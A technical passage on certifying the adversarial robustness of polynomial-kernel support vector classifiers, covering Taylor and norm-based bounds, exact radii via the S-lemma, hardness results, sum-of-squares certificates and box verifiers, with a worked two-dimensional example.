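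The Taylor radius with the full g_2 cannot exceed this ratio, because ω(r) is at least g_1 r. The gap between the two shows how much the higher terms reduce the radius. For a kernel of degree 2, the ratio is a certified radius if M has no harmful eigenvalue, but proving this requires the second derivatives.

Attackers can use the same linear approximation without a guarantee, since they can check whether the prediction has changed. Hein and Andriushchenko's attack finds the smallest perturbation that would change a linearised classifier's prediction while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This perturbation may not change the real classifier's prediction, so they use binary search to adjust the target change in score until the perturbed image lies on the decision boundary.

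### Large radii and high degrees

The certificate weakens when the margin is large enough for the higher terms to matter. It bounds each term using that term's worst direction and sign, even though all the terms share a single δ. In one dimension the Frobenius norms lose nothing, so the score x^d − 1 with d ≥ 2 isolates this effect. At x = 100, the exact radius is 99, but the certified radius is 41.4 at degree 2, 26.0 at degree 3 and 8.0 at degree 9. When x moves toward the origin, the terms of the expansion alternate in sign and largely cancel, but the bound adds their absolute values.

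In higher dimensions, the Frobenius norms add a second loss. For a tensor with k indices in n dimensions, the Frobenius norm can be up to n^((k−1)/2) times the spectral norm. Kozhasov and Tonelli-Cueto (2022), in *Probabilistic bounds on best rank-one approximation ratio*, prove that for fixed k some symmetric tensors come within a constant factor of this limit as n grows. In two dimensions, Agrachev and colleagues find that the largest possible ratio is √(2^(k−1)), which is 2 for k = 3 and 16 for k = 9. The hexagon's cubic attains this ratio, with spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 2. Using the spectral norm for this cubic would raise the certified radius only from 0.256 to 0.260, because the cubic term is small at that distance.

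For 784 pixels, the Frobenius norm can exceed the spectral norm by a factor of at most 28 for a matrix and 784 for a tensor with three indices. This is a good reason to compute the spectral norm of M despite the extra computation. The radius shrinks by less than these factors. When the cubic term dominates, inflating g_3 by 784 reduces the radius by a factor of about 9, the cube root of 784. With all degrees included, using Frobenius norms reduces the radius by at most a factor of √n, because n^((k−1)/2) r^k is never larger than (√n·r)^k.

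A matrix calculation can recover some of this loss at degree 3. Arrange the entries of the tensor as a matrix with n rows and n² columns. The spectral norm of this matrix lies between the tensor's spectral and Frobenius norms, and with v_i = β_i a_i^(d−3), it is (d choose 3) times the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix

Σ_ij v_i v_j (x_i·x_j)² x_i x_jᵀ.

For 784 perpendicular support vectors of length 1 with equal |v_i|, this gives the exact spectral norm, while the Frobenius norm is 28 times the spectral norm. When d = 3, the matrix is the same for every input, so one eigenvalue computation is enough.

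Another remedy is to divide a large region into small pieces and expand the score around the centre of each. Entesari and Fazlyab tested this on a neural network that controls a simulated quadrotor with a six-dimensional state. Compared with a method that used only gradients and a curvature bound, using the Hessian at a tolerance of 0.01 reduced the average number of pieces from 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At a tolerance of 0.001, it reduced the number of pieces from 1.6 million to 435,000, but the time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds. Dividing the region is rarely practical for images, because halving every side of a box in n dimensions produces 2ⁿ pieces.

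## When the exact radius can be computed

For a degree-two kernel, the Taylor expansion has only two terms. For ℓ2 perturbations, a program can find the exact radius by treating them together instead of bounding each one separately.

### Degree two with an ℓ2 limit

Collecting the support vectors of a degree-2 classifier gives

f(x) = xᵀMx + v·x + b, with M = Σ β_i x_i x_iᵀ and v = 2c Σ β_i x_i.

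Suppose f(x) = m > 0, replacing f by −f if necessary, and let p = 2Mx + v be the gradient of f at x. The score at x + δ is m + p·δ + δᵀMδ, and the exact radius is the length of the shortest δ that makes the score zero.

This problem is usually not convex. For the score u² − v², the boundary consists of the lines v = u and v = −u. Each line has its own point nearest to the input (2, 1), and a local search can stop at the farther of the two.

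A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 reduces the problem to one unknown. At a stationary point of ‖δ‖² + λf(x + δ), the derivative in δ is zero, so

(I + λM)δ = −(λ/2)p.

In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of M, this splits into n separate equations. If μ_k is the k-th eigenvalue and p_k is the component of p along its eigenvector, then

δ_k = −λp_k / (2(1 + λμ_k)),

and the score at x + δ is

h(λ) = m − ¼ Σ_k p_k² λ(2 + λμ_k)/(1 + λμ_k)².

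The k-th term of the sum has derivative 2p_k²/(1 + λμ_k)³, so h decreases as λ increases from zero, as long as every 1 + λμ_k is positive. In that range h has at most one root, and bisection or Newton's method finds it.

At (2, 1), the margin is 3, the gradient is (4, −2) and the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the range is 0 ≤ λ < 1. The only root of h(λ) = 0 in this range is λ = 1/3, which gives δ = (−½, ½) and a radius of 0.707. The other root, λ = 3, gives the nearest point on the other line, at distance 2.12.

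The root inside the range always gives the shortest perturbation. There, I + λM is positive definite, so ‖δ‖² + λf(x + δ) is a convex function of δ even though f is not convex. Let δ* be its minimiser, where the score is zero. Any δ that changes the prediction has f(x + δ) ≤ 0, and therefore

‖δ‖² ≥ ‖δ‖² + λf(x + δ) ≥ ‖δ*‖².

In the example, this argument amounts to the identity

f(x + δ) = 3(½ − ‖δ‖²) + 4(δ_1 + ½)² + 2(δ_2 − ½)².

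If ‖δ‖² ≤ ½, nothing on the right is negative, so the score cannot be negative either.

### The S-lemma and the boundary case

The argument needs a suitable λ to exist. The S-lemma guarantees this whenever the score is negative somewhere. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, state it for two quadratic functions F and G, neither of which has to be convex, where F is negative at some point. If G ≤ 0 wherever F ≤ 0, then some λ ≥ 0 makes λF − G non-negative everywhere. Now take F = f(x + δ) and G = s − ‖δ‖². If every perturbation that changes the prediction has squared length at least s, some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

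‖δ‖² − s + λf(x + δ) ≥ 0 for all δ.

Sometimes the suitable λ is the endpoint of the range. At the input (1, 0), the gradient of the score u² − v² has no component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue −1. Here h(λ) = 1/(1 + λ)², which equals ¼ at λ = 1. At that endpoint, the equation for δ_2 becomes 0 = 0, so δ_2 can take any value. Choosing δ_2 = ±½ reduces the remaining score of ¼ to zero. With δ_1 = −½, this gives both of the nearest boundary points and the exact radius of 0.707 found earlier. A program has to check for this case because a root-finder that searches only inside the range will not find this λ.

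Stopping the search early is safe if the program reports the right quantity. For any λ in the range, the minimum of ‖δ‖² + λf(x + δ) over δ is

s(λ) = λm − ¼ Σ_k λ²p_k²/(1 + λμ_k),

and √s(λ) is a certified radius whenever s(λ) is positive. In the example at (2, 1), λ = 0.3 instead of 1/3 certifies 0.703 instead of 0.707.

The same eigendecomposition of M works for every input. Expressing the gradient in the eigenvectors then takes about 600,000 multiplications for an input of 784 pixels, and each trial value of λ takes a few thousand more. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) projects points onto ellipsoids in the same way, using Newton's method. *Projections onto hyperbolas or bilinear constraint sets in Hilbert spaces* (2021) treats the non-convex constraint ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² = 2, where the eigenvalues are again 1 and −1, and finds the multiplier as the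 only root between −1 and 1 of a single equation.

Kuelbs and colleagues instead maximise s with a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Their classifiers are two-layer networks with a quadratic activation function, so their scores are quadratic polynomials, like those of a degree-2 kernel classifier. They used the program to measure how far correctly classified breast-cancer samples lay from the decision boundary.

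### A cheaper bound from the same matrix

When even one gradient per input is too expensive, M and v give a bound that depends on the input only through its length. The change in score is 2xᵀMδ + δᵀMδ + v·δ, so with ‖M‖ for the spectral norm,

ω(r) = ‖M‖r(2‖x‖ + r) + ‖v‖r.

This bound is never looser than the feature-space bound. The feature-space norm satisfies ‖w‖² = ‖M‖_F² + ‖v‖²/(2c) for c > 0, where the Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F is at least ‖M‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the feature-space bound is at least ‖M‖_F r(2‖x‖ + r) + ‖v‖r. The Taylor bound is at least as tight as this one, because the gradient 2Mx + v has norm at most 2‖M‖‖x‖ + ‖v‖. The two bounds give the same radii for 100uv at (1, 1) and for u² − v² at (1, 0).

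### A box is harder than a ball

An ℓ2 limit on the perturbation δ is a single quadratic inequality, ‖δ‖² ≤ r². An ℓ∞ limit is n quadratic inequalities, δ_k² ≤ r² for each coordinate k, but the S-lemma applies to only one. If we extend the lemma's condition by giving each inequality its own multiplier, multipliers that satisfy it still prove that an input is robust, but a robust input may have no such multipliers.

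Computing the exact ℓ∞ radius is NP-hard in general, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. To prove the hardness, give each vertex of a graph a coordinate, and let the score be m plus the sum of z_i z_j over all edges. This score is linear in each coordinate separately, so its minimum over a box around the origin occurs at a corner, where every z_i is r or −r. An edge then contributes −r² if its ends have opposite signs and r² otherwise. Let e be the number of edges and k the largest number that can be separated by dividing the vertices into two groups. The lowest score is m − r²(2k − e), so the exact ℓ∞ radius at the origin is √(m/(2k − e)). Since m and e are known, computing this radius would also give k, which is NP-hard to find.

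*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) therefore gives a polynomial-time approximation algorithm for degree-2 classifiers. For a given r, the algorithm either proves that no ℓ∞ perturbation up to r changes the prediction or, with high probability, finds a perturbation of size at most Cr√(log n) that changes it, where C is a constant. Raising r until the proof fails brackets the exact radius to within a factor of order √(log n). For n = 784 pixels, C√(log n) is about 2.6C.

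The algorithm has two stages:

1. Relax the problem. Replace each coordinate δ_k with a vector u_k of length at most r, replace the constant 1 with a unit vector u_0, and replace products with dot products. Finding the largest possible fall in the score is now a semidefinite program. Every real perturbation corresponds to one choice of vectors, so if even the relaxed problem cannot bring the score to zero, the input is robust.
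2. Otherwise, convert the vectors back into numbers. Draw a random Gaussian vector ζ and set δ_k = u_k·u_0 + u_k^⊥·ζ, where u_k^⊥ is the part of u_k perpendicular to u_0. The expected value of δ_jδ_k is exactly u_j·u_k, so the expected score equals the relaxed optimum. With at least some constant probability, a draw does as well as this expectation, and a few repetitions find one that does.

The factor √(log n) enters in the second stage because each δ_k is Gaussian with standard deviation at most r, and the largest of n such numbers is typically of order r√(log n).

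Awasthi and colleagues think a better factor is unlikely. Even for quadratic forms with no diagonal terms, an algorithm that approximated the radius to within a factor γ could also be used to approximate the maximum of a quadratic form over vectors with entries ±1 to within a factor of order γ². That maximisation problem is well studied. The best known polynomial-time algorithm for it achieves a factor of order log n, and approximating it to within (log n)^a, for some constant a > 0, is hard under standard assumptions.

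Training faces a similar barrier. If some degree-2 classifier makes no errors under perturbations up to r, a polynomial-time algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues learns a classifier with few errors under perturbations up to r/γ, where γ is of order √(log n). They also prove that a substantially smaller γ would imply a better approximation for the quadratic problem. To prove this, they construct about n² training points that force any robust classifier to be close to a chosen hard polynomial. Otherwise, a learner could avoid the hardness of checking a given classifier by choosing one that is easier to check.

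### Higher degrees and Banach's theorem

At degree three, the exact problem becomes hard even for ℓ2 perturbations. Take c = 0 and replace M with the tensor T = Σ β_i x_i^⊗d, where x_i^⊗d is the array of all products of d coordinates of x_i. As a function of d vectors,

T(y_1, …, y_d) = Σ β_i (x_i·y_1)(x_i·y_2)…(x_i·y_d),

and the score is f(x) = T(x, …, x) + b. The spectral norm ‖T‖ is the largest absolute value of T over d unit vectors, which may all be different.

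The slope of f at x in the direction of a unit vector u is d·T(x, …, x, u), so its absolute value is at most d‖T‖ on the unit ball. Banach's theorem shows that, for a symmetric tensor, the maximum of |T| over d unit vectors is attained by using a single unit vector x* in all d positions. The slope at x* along x* is therefore d‖T‖ in absolute value, and the Lipschitz constant of the score on the unit ball is exactly d‖T‖. On a ball of radius R around the origin, it is dR^(d−1)‖T‖. According to *Spectral norm of a symmetric tensor and its computation* (2018), mathematicians have rediscovered Banach's theorem several times since 1938.

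The spectral norm of T is also the smallest constant B for which the closed-form radius (‖x‖^d + m/B)^(1/d) − ‖x‖ is valid for every input. The feature-space bound sets B to ‖w‖, the Frobenius norm of T.

For example, suppose the training points (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) have the label +1, and (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) have the label −1. With the kernel (x·y)³ and C above 1/24, training gives coefficients ±1/24 and a bias of zero, so the score for an input (s, t, u) is stu. On the unit sphere, stu is largest when all three coordinates are equal, so ‖T‖ = 1/(3√3) ≈ 0.192. The Frobenius norm is 1/√6 ≈ 0.408, about twice as large.

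At the input (1, 1, 1), the margin is 1 and the exact radius is also 1, because some coordinate has to reach zero. The closed form certifies 0.238 with the Frobenius norm and 0.450 with the spectral norm. The Taylor bound certifies 0.443 without the spectral norm of T, since it uses a Frobenius norm only for the cubic term.

In high dimensions, the ratio between the two norms can be much larger, though at degree 3 it is at most n. The explicit constants of Kozhasov and Tonelli-Cueto imply that some symmetric tensor has a ratio of at least about n/29, so for 784 pixels the largest ratio is between about 27 and 784.

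*Maximum relative distance between real rank-two and rank-one tensors* (2021) proves that, with only two support vectors, the ratio for degree d is at most (1 − 1/d)^(−(d−1)/2) in any dimension. This bound is 1.5 at degree 3 and never exceeds √e ≈ 1.65.

For degree 3, the eigenvalue bound from the previous section often falls between the two norms. For the score stu, it gives 0.236. *Upper bounds for the spectral norm of symmetric tensors* (2021) studies such bounds.

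### Why the spectral norm is hard to compute

Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, prove that computing the spectral norm of a symmetric tensor with three indices is NP-hard. They assign a variable x_i to each vertex i of a graph and a variable y_ij to each pair of vertices, then sum the products x_i x_j y_ij over all pairs not joined by an edge. Nesterov showed that the maximum of this cubic polynomial on the unit sphere is √(2(1 − 1/α)/27), where α is the size of the largest stable set (a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them). Computing α is NP-hard, so computing this maximum is too.

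Kernel classifiers can still produce these hard cases even though T is a weighted sum of powers x_i^⊗d, because every symmetric tensor can be written in this form (*The Spectral Theory of Tensors (Rough Version)*, 2012).

The problem is also hard for classifiers produced by ordinary training. The score stu is Nesterov's polynomial for the graph with two vertices and no edge. For a larger graph, take four such training points for every pair of vertices not joined by an edge, with entries ±1 in the three positions x_i, x_j and y_ij and zeros elsewhere. At each point, the products for all other pairs are zero, so coefficients of ±1/24 again give every point a margin of exactly 1. Support vector training therefore returns Nesterov's polynomial. The Lipschitz constant of the trained score on the unit ball is √(⅔(1 − 1/α)), and a program that could always compute it would also find the largest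 stable set.

Computing the constant to high precision is also hard. When α increases by one, the constant changes by a relative amount of about 1/(2α²). An algorithm that reached any relative error ε in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε could distinguish these values, so Hillar and Lim conclude that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. Their result does not rule out cruder approximations. *Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard* (2026) gives a stronger hardness result for deciding whether the norm reaches a given threshold. This problem is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

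Exact ℓ2 radii are no easier to compute than the tensor norm ‖T‖. For odd d, the exact radius of T(x, …, x) + b at the origin is (|b|/‖T‖)^(1/d), so the radius and b determine ‖T‖.

### Sum-of-squares certificates

The identity that proved the radius at (2, 1) has a version for higher degrees. Suppose

f(x + δ) = σ_0(δ) + σ_1(δ)(r² − ‖δ‖²),

where σ_0 and σ_1 are sums of squares of polynomials. Neither can be negative, so the score is at least zero for every δ of length up to r. At degree two, the S-lemma guarantees that a constant σ_1 is enough. Higher degrees may need polynomials for σ_1, and higher-degree polynomials can prove larger radii.

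A semidefinite program can search for these sums of squares. A polynomial σ is a sum of squares exactly when σ(δ) = zᵀQz, where z lists the monomials up to half the degree of σ and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Matching the coefficients on both sides of the identity gives linear equations in the entries of the matrices. Jean Lasserre and Pablo Parrilo independently developed this method around 2000. Raising the permitted degree never loosens the bound on the lowest score, and over a ball the bounds converge to the true minimum. In general, no one knows in advance what degree will be enough.

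For the score stu at (1, 1, 1), degree 6 is enough to prove the exact radius. Write δ = (a, b, c), using b and c here for coordinates of the perturbation. The score is (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c), and

1 + a = ½[(1 + a)² + b² + c² + (1 − ‖δ‖²)].

The other two factors have the same form. Multiplying the factors out gives terms that are each a sum of squares times a power of 1 − ‖δ‖², because products of sums of squares are also sums of squares. Terms with even powers go into σ_0, since even powers are squares, and terms with odd powers have one factor of 1 − ‖δ‖² left over, so they go into the σ_1 term. This proves a radius of 1, more than twice the radius certified using the spectral norm.

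The amount of computation rises steeply with the dimension. For a cubic score, z must contain at least all monomials up to degree 2. With 784 pixels there are 308,505 such monomials, so Q has about 95 billion entries. With 20 variables, z has 231 entries and the program is small.

Computing the exact ℓ2 radius is a small problem when the classifier has few support vectors. The score depends on an input only through its dot products with the support vectors, so a perturbation perpendicular to all of them doesn't change the score. The shortest δ that changes the prediction therefore lies in the span of the N support vectors, which has at most N dimensions. If a classifier of 784-pixel images has only 20 support vectors, the problem has at most 20 variables. With 1,000 support vectors, it usually still has 784. The reduction fails for ℓ∞ perturbations because a component outside the span can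 lower the largest coordinate of δ.

### Listing every candidate

Another exact method finds all the points on the boundary where the distance from the input is stationary and keeps the nearest. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) does this with homotopy continuation, which starts from a system of equations with known solutions and follows each solution as the system changes into the one of interest. The method follows complex solutions as well as real ones, but only the real ones are points on the boundary.

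For a two-layer network with powers of degree d and generic weights, they prove that the number of complex solutions is

d[1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)], where m = min{n, h}

and h is the number of hidden units, which correspond to support vectors. (Here m is a dimension, not a margin.) At degree two the count is only 2m, and the S-lemma picks out the right solution without listing them. At degree three it is 3(2^m − 1), which is 21 for m = 3, about 3.1 million for m = 20, and a number with 237 digits for m = 784.

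With several classes, the method compares the predicted class with one rival at a time. It doesn't need to check whether a third class scores higher still at the point it finds. If one does, that class's score must have passed the predicted class's score earlier on the straight line from the input to that point, so the comparison with that class gives a smaller distance.

Homotopy continuation proves a radius only if it finds every relevant solution. If it loses the path to the nearest boundary point, the reported radius is too large. Apart from numerical error, a sum-of-squares program that stops at a low degree may give a radius that is too small, but never one that is too large.

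### What hardness means for a trained classifier

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm computes the exact ℓ2 radius for every cubic classifier, or the exact ℓ∞ radius for every quadratic one. The radius may still be easy to compute for a particular classifier if it has few support vectors, its support vectors are nearly perpendicular, or its polynomial has fewer stationary points than a generic one. Alexandr and colleagues counted the stationary points for the cubic boundaries of small attention modules, the components that relate words to one another in language models. With ten input variables, the counts ranged from 7 to 1,155, depending on the architecture, compared with 3,069 for a generic cubic.

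A certificate can be exact for a particular input even when computing the exact radius is hard in general. If an attack finds a perturbation of the same size as the certified radius, that size is the exact radius. For the score stu at (1, 1, 1), the perturbation (−1, 0, 0) reaches the boundary at distance 1, which matches the radius certified by the sum-of-squares proof. When the attack distance and the certified radius differ, the attack may be weak or the certificate loose, and hardness results don't determine which.

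## All the bounds on one small classifier

Ranzato and Zanella begin their paper with a classifier small enough to check by hand. It classifies points in the plane using the kernel (x·y)² and four support vectors. They ask whether the prediction at (5, 1) can change when each coordinate moves by at most 1. The exact ℓ2 radius at this point is easy to compute, so the example shows how much of that radius each bound certifies.

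### The score and its slope

For each support vector, the table lists the signed coefficient β_i, the dot product a_i with the input (5, 1), and its contributions to the score and the gradient.

| x_i | β_i | a_i | β_i a_i² | 2β_i a_i x_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | 0.000536 | 47 | 1.184 | (0.403, 0.353) |
| (10, −4) | −0.00378 | 46 | −7.998 | (−3.478, 1.391) |
| (8, 1) | −0.000923 | 41 | −1.552 | (−0.605, −0.076) |
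| (9, −5) | 0.00417 | 40 | 6.672 | (3.002, −1.668) |

The contributions to the score add up to −1.694. Adding the bias of 3.33 gives a score of 1.636, so the predicted class is +1 and the margin is 1.636. The gradient is (−0.678, 0.000).

The published formula multiplies the listed weights by the labels, but two of the weights are already negative. Applying the labels again would make all four coefficients positive, and the score could never reach zero. Three checks support reading the listed values as coefficients that already include the labels. The values add up to zero within rounding. They give the four support vectors scores of 1.01, −0.96, −0.98 and 1.04, close to the ±1 expected at the edge of the strip. They also reproduce the score range that Ranzato and Zanella report for interval arithmetic.

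The listed values have only three significant digits. Ranzato and Zanella calculate a slope of 0.681 where the rounded values give 0.678, so the larger radii below may differ from the original classifier's by about 0.01.

Adding up the matrices β_i x_i x_iᵀ gives

M = [[−0.0650, −0.0138], [−0.0138, 0.0691]].

The top-left entry, for example, is 0.0343 − 0.3780 − 0.0591 + 0.3378. For an input (u, v), the score is therefore

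f(u, v) = −0.0650u² − 0.0276uv + 0.0691v² + 3.33.

The eigenvalues of M are 0.0705 and −0.0664. Because they have opposite signs, the decision boundary is a hyperbola.

### The certified radii

With c = 0, three of the bounds have the closed-form radius √(‖x‖² + m/B) − ‖x‖, where ‖x‖² = 26 at (5, 1). They differ only in the constant B:

- Σ|β_i|‖x_i‖² = 0.0606 + 0.4385 + 0.0600 + 0.4420 = 1.001;
- the feature-space norm ‖w‖, which is the Frobenius norm of M, 0.0969;
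- the spectral norm of M, 0.0705.

The other two bounds each require solving a quadratic equation for r. The term-by-term bound gives 8.326r + 1.001r² = 1.636, and the Taylor bound gives 0.678r + 0.0705r² = 1.636.

The next table adds a second input, (9, 1), which lies on the other side of the boundary and has a score of −2.114. The slope column shows how fast each bound allows the score to change at (5, 1). Radii are rounded to the nearest digit, but a program that issues certificates should round them down.

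| Bound | Slope at (5, 1) | Radius at (5, 1) | Radius at (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ\|β_i\|‖x_i‖² | 10.21 | 0.158 | 0.116 |
| Term by term | 8.33 | 0.192 | 0.135 |
| Feature-space norm | 0.988 | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| Spectral norm | 0.719 | 1.92 | 1.53 |
| Gradient and curvature | 0.678 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| Exact | 0.678 | 2.02 | 1.97 |

The first bound, which Maggioni and Spinelli use in their training constraint, treats every support vector as if it pointed in the same direction as the input. The term-by-term bound uses the actual dot products. The support vector (9, −5) has a dot product of 40 with the input, while the product of their lengths is 52.5. Using the dot products raises the certified radius from 0.158 to 0.192.

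The feature-space norm raises the guaranteed radius to 1.45, about nine times the first value, because it accounts for the cancellation between support vectors. Most of the cancellation comes from (10, −4) and (9, −5), which point in directions about 7° apart and have coefficients of opposite sign. Their contributions to w in feature space have lengths 0.438 and 0.442. The first two bounds in effect add these lengths to get 0.880, but the sum of the two contributions has length only 0.079. Over all four support vectors, the lengths add up to 1.001, while w has length 0.0969.

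The same effect occurs in the gradient. The four vectors in the last column of the first table have lengths 0.54, 3.75, 0.61 and 3.43, which add up to the term-by-term slope of 8.33. The gradient is the sum of the vectors themselves and has length 0.678, so the term-by-term bound overstates the slope by a factor of 12.

The feature-space bound is still looser than necessary. By Fiedler's theorem, 0.0969 is a Lipschitz constant for the score with respect to distance between feature vectors, so φ must move at least 1.636/0.0969 = 16.9 before the score can reach zero. But φ has to move 24.5 to reach the nearest boundary point, because the shortest path in feature space does not stay within the images of real inputs.

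The spectral norm recovers much of this loss by using only the larger eigenvalue, which raises the radius from 1.45 to 1.92. The Frobenius norm combines both eigenvalues, √(0.0705² + 0.0664²) = 0.0969, although no single perturbation direction gets the full effect of both.

The gradient gives a smaller gain, from 1.92 to 2.00. The spectral-norm bound uses a slope of 0.719, which is what the slope would be if the input lay along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.0705. The input (5, 1) lies within 6° of the other eigenvector, and the slope there is 0.678.

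At this input, only negative curvature can help bring the score to zero. Replacing 0.0705 with 0.0664 in the Taylor bound raises the certified radius to 2.016, just below the exact radius of 2.019. The same refinement, counting only changes that lower the score, raises the term-by-term radius only slightly, from 0.192 to 0.197.

The method of Hein and Andriushchenko, adapted to this kernel, gives a certified radius of 0.44, which lies between these two groups. Its bound on the slope rises from 0.678 at the input to 3.72 at that distance.

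### The exact radius and a second input

The Lagrange equation for the exact radius has the solution λ ≈ 4.28. The shortest perturbation to the boundary is about (2.017, 0.092), which leads to the point (7.02, 1.09). Even a rough guess for λ gives a good certificate, since λ = 4 guarantees a radius of 2.013.

The distance from (5, 1) to the hyperbola is also stationary at a second real point, about (−7.06, −0.55), which is on the other branch and 12.16 away. Alexandr and colleagues count four complex stationary points for a generic quadratic boundary in the plane, of which only two are real here. In their example, also a hyperbola, some inputs have two real stationary points and others have four.

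The input (5, 1) is a favourable case for the bounds. Those based on ‖x‖ assume a perturbation in the worst direction, directly away from the origin, and the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class is only 9° from that direction.

The boundary point nearest to (9, 1) lies toward the origin. The exact radius, 1.97, is almost the same as at (5, 1), but every certified radius is smaller. The bound from gradient and curvature certifies 81% of the exact radius, compared with 99% at (5, 1). The slope decreases on the way to the boundary, as it does from the point 7 in the one-dimensional example, and the bound does not account for this.

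Dividing the margin by the slope at the input overestimates the exact radius at (5, 1), where it gives 2.41, and underestimates it at (9, 1), where it gives 1.76.

### The box around (5, 1)

The published question concerns ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 1, so u ranges from 4 to 6 and v from 0 to 2. Over this box, the true score ranges from 0.89 to 2.35 and the prediction never changes. The lowest score occurs at (6, 1.2), on an edge of the box but not at a corner.

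Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, gives a range of −9.23 to 12.74 and therefore fails to prove robustness. The two nearly parallel support vectors account for most of the error. The dot product with (10, −4) ranges from 32 to 60, and the one with (9, −5) from 26 to 54. For its lower bound, interval arithmetic combines 60 for the first with 26 for the second, and their contributions add up to −13.6 + 2.8 = −10.8. But the first dot product is 60 only at (6, 0), where the second is 54 and the contributions add up to −13.6 + 12.2 = −1.4.

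Affine arithmetic, which also records how each quantity depends on the input coordinates, succeeds. Ranzato and Zanella write the coordinates as 5 + ε_1 and 1 + ε_2, with each ε between −1 and 1, and obtain a score range of 0.20 to 3.07. Their printed calculation replaces ε_1² and ε_2² with 1, although these squares can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The multiplication rule later in their paper gives a range of 0.14 to 3.25, which is still positive.

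The feature-space bound proves the same result from two numbers, ‖w‖ and ‖x‖. The box lies inside an ℓ2 ball of radius √2 ≈ 1.414, which is smaller than the certified radius of 1.45. Within this ball, the score can fall by at most 1.591, so it stays at or above 0.045. The small difference due to rounded coefficients does not affect the conclusion.

The next table compares these methods, using the rounded coefficients throughout and the corrected rule for affine arithmetic.

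| Method | Lowest score proved on the box | Largest half-width proved |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −9.22 | 0.149 |
| Feature-space norm | 0.045 | 1.03 |
| Affine arithmetic | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| Spectral norm | 0.48 | 1.35 |
| Gradient and curvature | 0.82 | 1.77 |
| Exact | 0.89 | 2.01 |

Affine arithmetic keeps the cancellation in the linear part of the score. Its coefficients for ε_1 and ε_2 are the two components of the gradient, so the linear part can lower the score by at most 0.678. But it bounds the squared terms separately for each support vector, which allows a further drop of 0.82. Summing over the support vectors first shows that the quadratic part can lower the score by at most 0.07.

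The gradient-and-curvature bound keeps the cancellation in both the gradient and the curvature. It uses the gradient's ℓ1 norm, as ℓ∞ perturbations require, and converts only the quadratic term from ℓ2. The gradient lies almost exactly along one axis, so its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are nearly equal. Converting the whole ℓ2 radius of 2.00 would certify a half-width of only 1.41.

### What changes with images and higher degrees

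The feature-space bound proves the box robust partly because the plane has only two dimensions. For a 784-pixel image, converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing by 28 instead of √2, so an ℓ2 certificate of 1.45 would guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.052.

Using the spectral norm instead of the Frobenius norm can help much more for images. In this example, the Frobenius norm is 1.37 times the spectral norm, close to the maximum of √2 for a 2 × 2 matrix. For images with 784 pixels, the ratio can reach 28.

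The ninefold gain from cancellation is not a rule of thumb for other classifiers. This classifier's feature space has only three dimensions, so its four contributions cannot all be mutually perpendicular. In the much larger feature space of an image classifier, a thousand contributions could be mutually perpendicular, and ‖w‖ could then be far smaller than the sum of their lengths even without cancellation between classes.

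Affine arithmetic may also do worse on realistic classifiers than on this one. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) reports that the existing verification method often performs poorly with nonlinear kernels. Even in this example, affine arithmetic proved robustness only up to a half-width of 1.06, about half the exact value, because it bounds the squared terms separately.

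At degree three and above, an exact calculation may have to compare many candidates for the nearest boundary point, but fewer may be real than the complex count suggests. For random two-layer networks of infinite width with a polynomial activation of degree d, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the expected number of real candidates grows no faster than d^(n/2) for a fixed number of inputs n, while the generic complex count grows like d^n. In the plane, where n = 2, the bound on the real count is proportional to d. For 784 pixels the exponent is 392, so the bound is too large to limit the search in practice.

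## Verifiers that check a whole box of inputs

A slope bound limits how fast the score can change and derives a safe distance from that. A box verifier works in the other direction. It takes a fixed box around the input and computes a lower limit on the score over the whole box. If the input has a positive score and the lower limit is also positive, the prediction cannot change inside the box. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". (For a negative score, the signs are reversed.)

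A box can give every coordinate its own range, so pixel limits are easy to respect. A black pixel has the value 0 and can only become brighter, so a permitted change of 0.03 gives it the range 0 to 0.03. A box can also restrict changes to a frame around the image. Ranzato and Zanella let the pixels in a border of fixed thickness take any value from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged. In a 28 × 28 image, a border two pixels wide has 208 pixels, so the change can have an ℓ2 length of up to √208, about 14.4. An ℓ2 ball of that radius would also allow an attacker to redraw the centre of the image.

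### Intervals and affine forms

SAVer, a verifier Ranzato and Zanella published in 2019, evaluates the kernel sum on sets of numbers instead of single numbers. In its simpler mode, these sets are intervals. The interval for x_i·x + c is exact. SAVer raises it to the power d, multiplies by β_i and adds the results, as if the support vectors' terms could vary independently.

Computing the power by repeated multiplication, as in the general procedure that Ranzato and Zanella describe, causes a second loss of precision. Interval multiplication allows the two factors to differ, so multiplying the interval from −1 to 1 by itself gives −1 to 1 again, even though a square is never negative. Computing the range of z^d directly avoids this loss.

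SAVer's second mode uses reduced affine forms. Such a form writes a quantity as

a_0 + a_1ε_1 + … + a_nε_n + a_rε_r,

where every ε lies between −1 and 1. Each of ε_1, …, ε_n gives the position of one input coordinate within its range. The last term, with a_r ≥ 0, collects every error that the linear part cannot express. When SAVer adds two forms, the coefficients of the same input coordinate can cancel. The error terms of different forms are unrelated, so their sizes must add.

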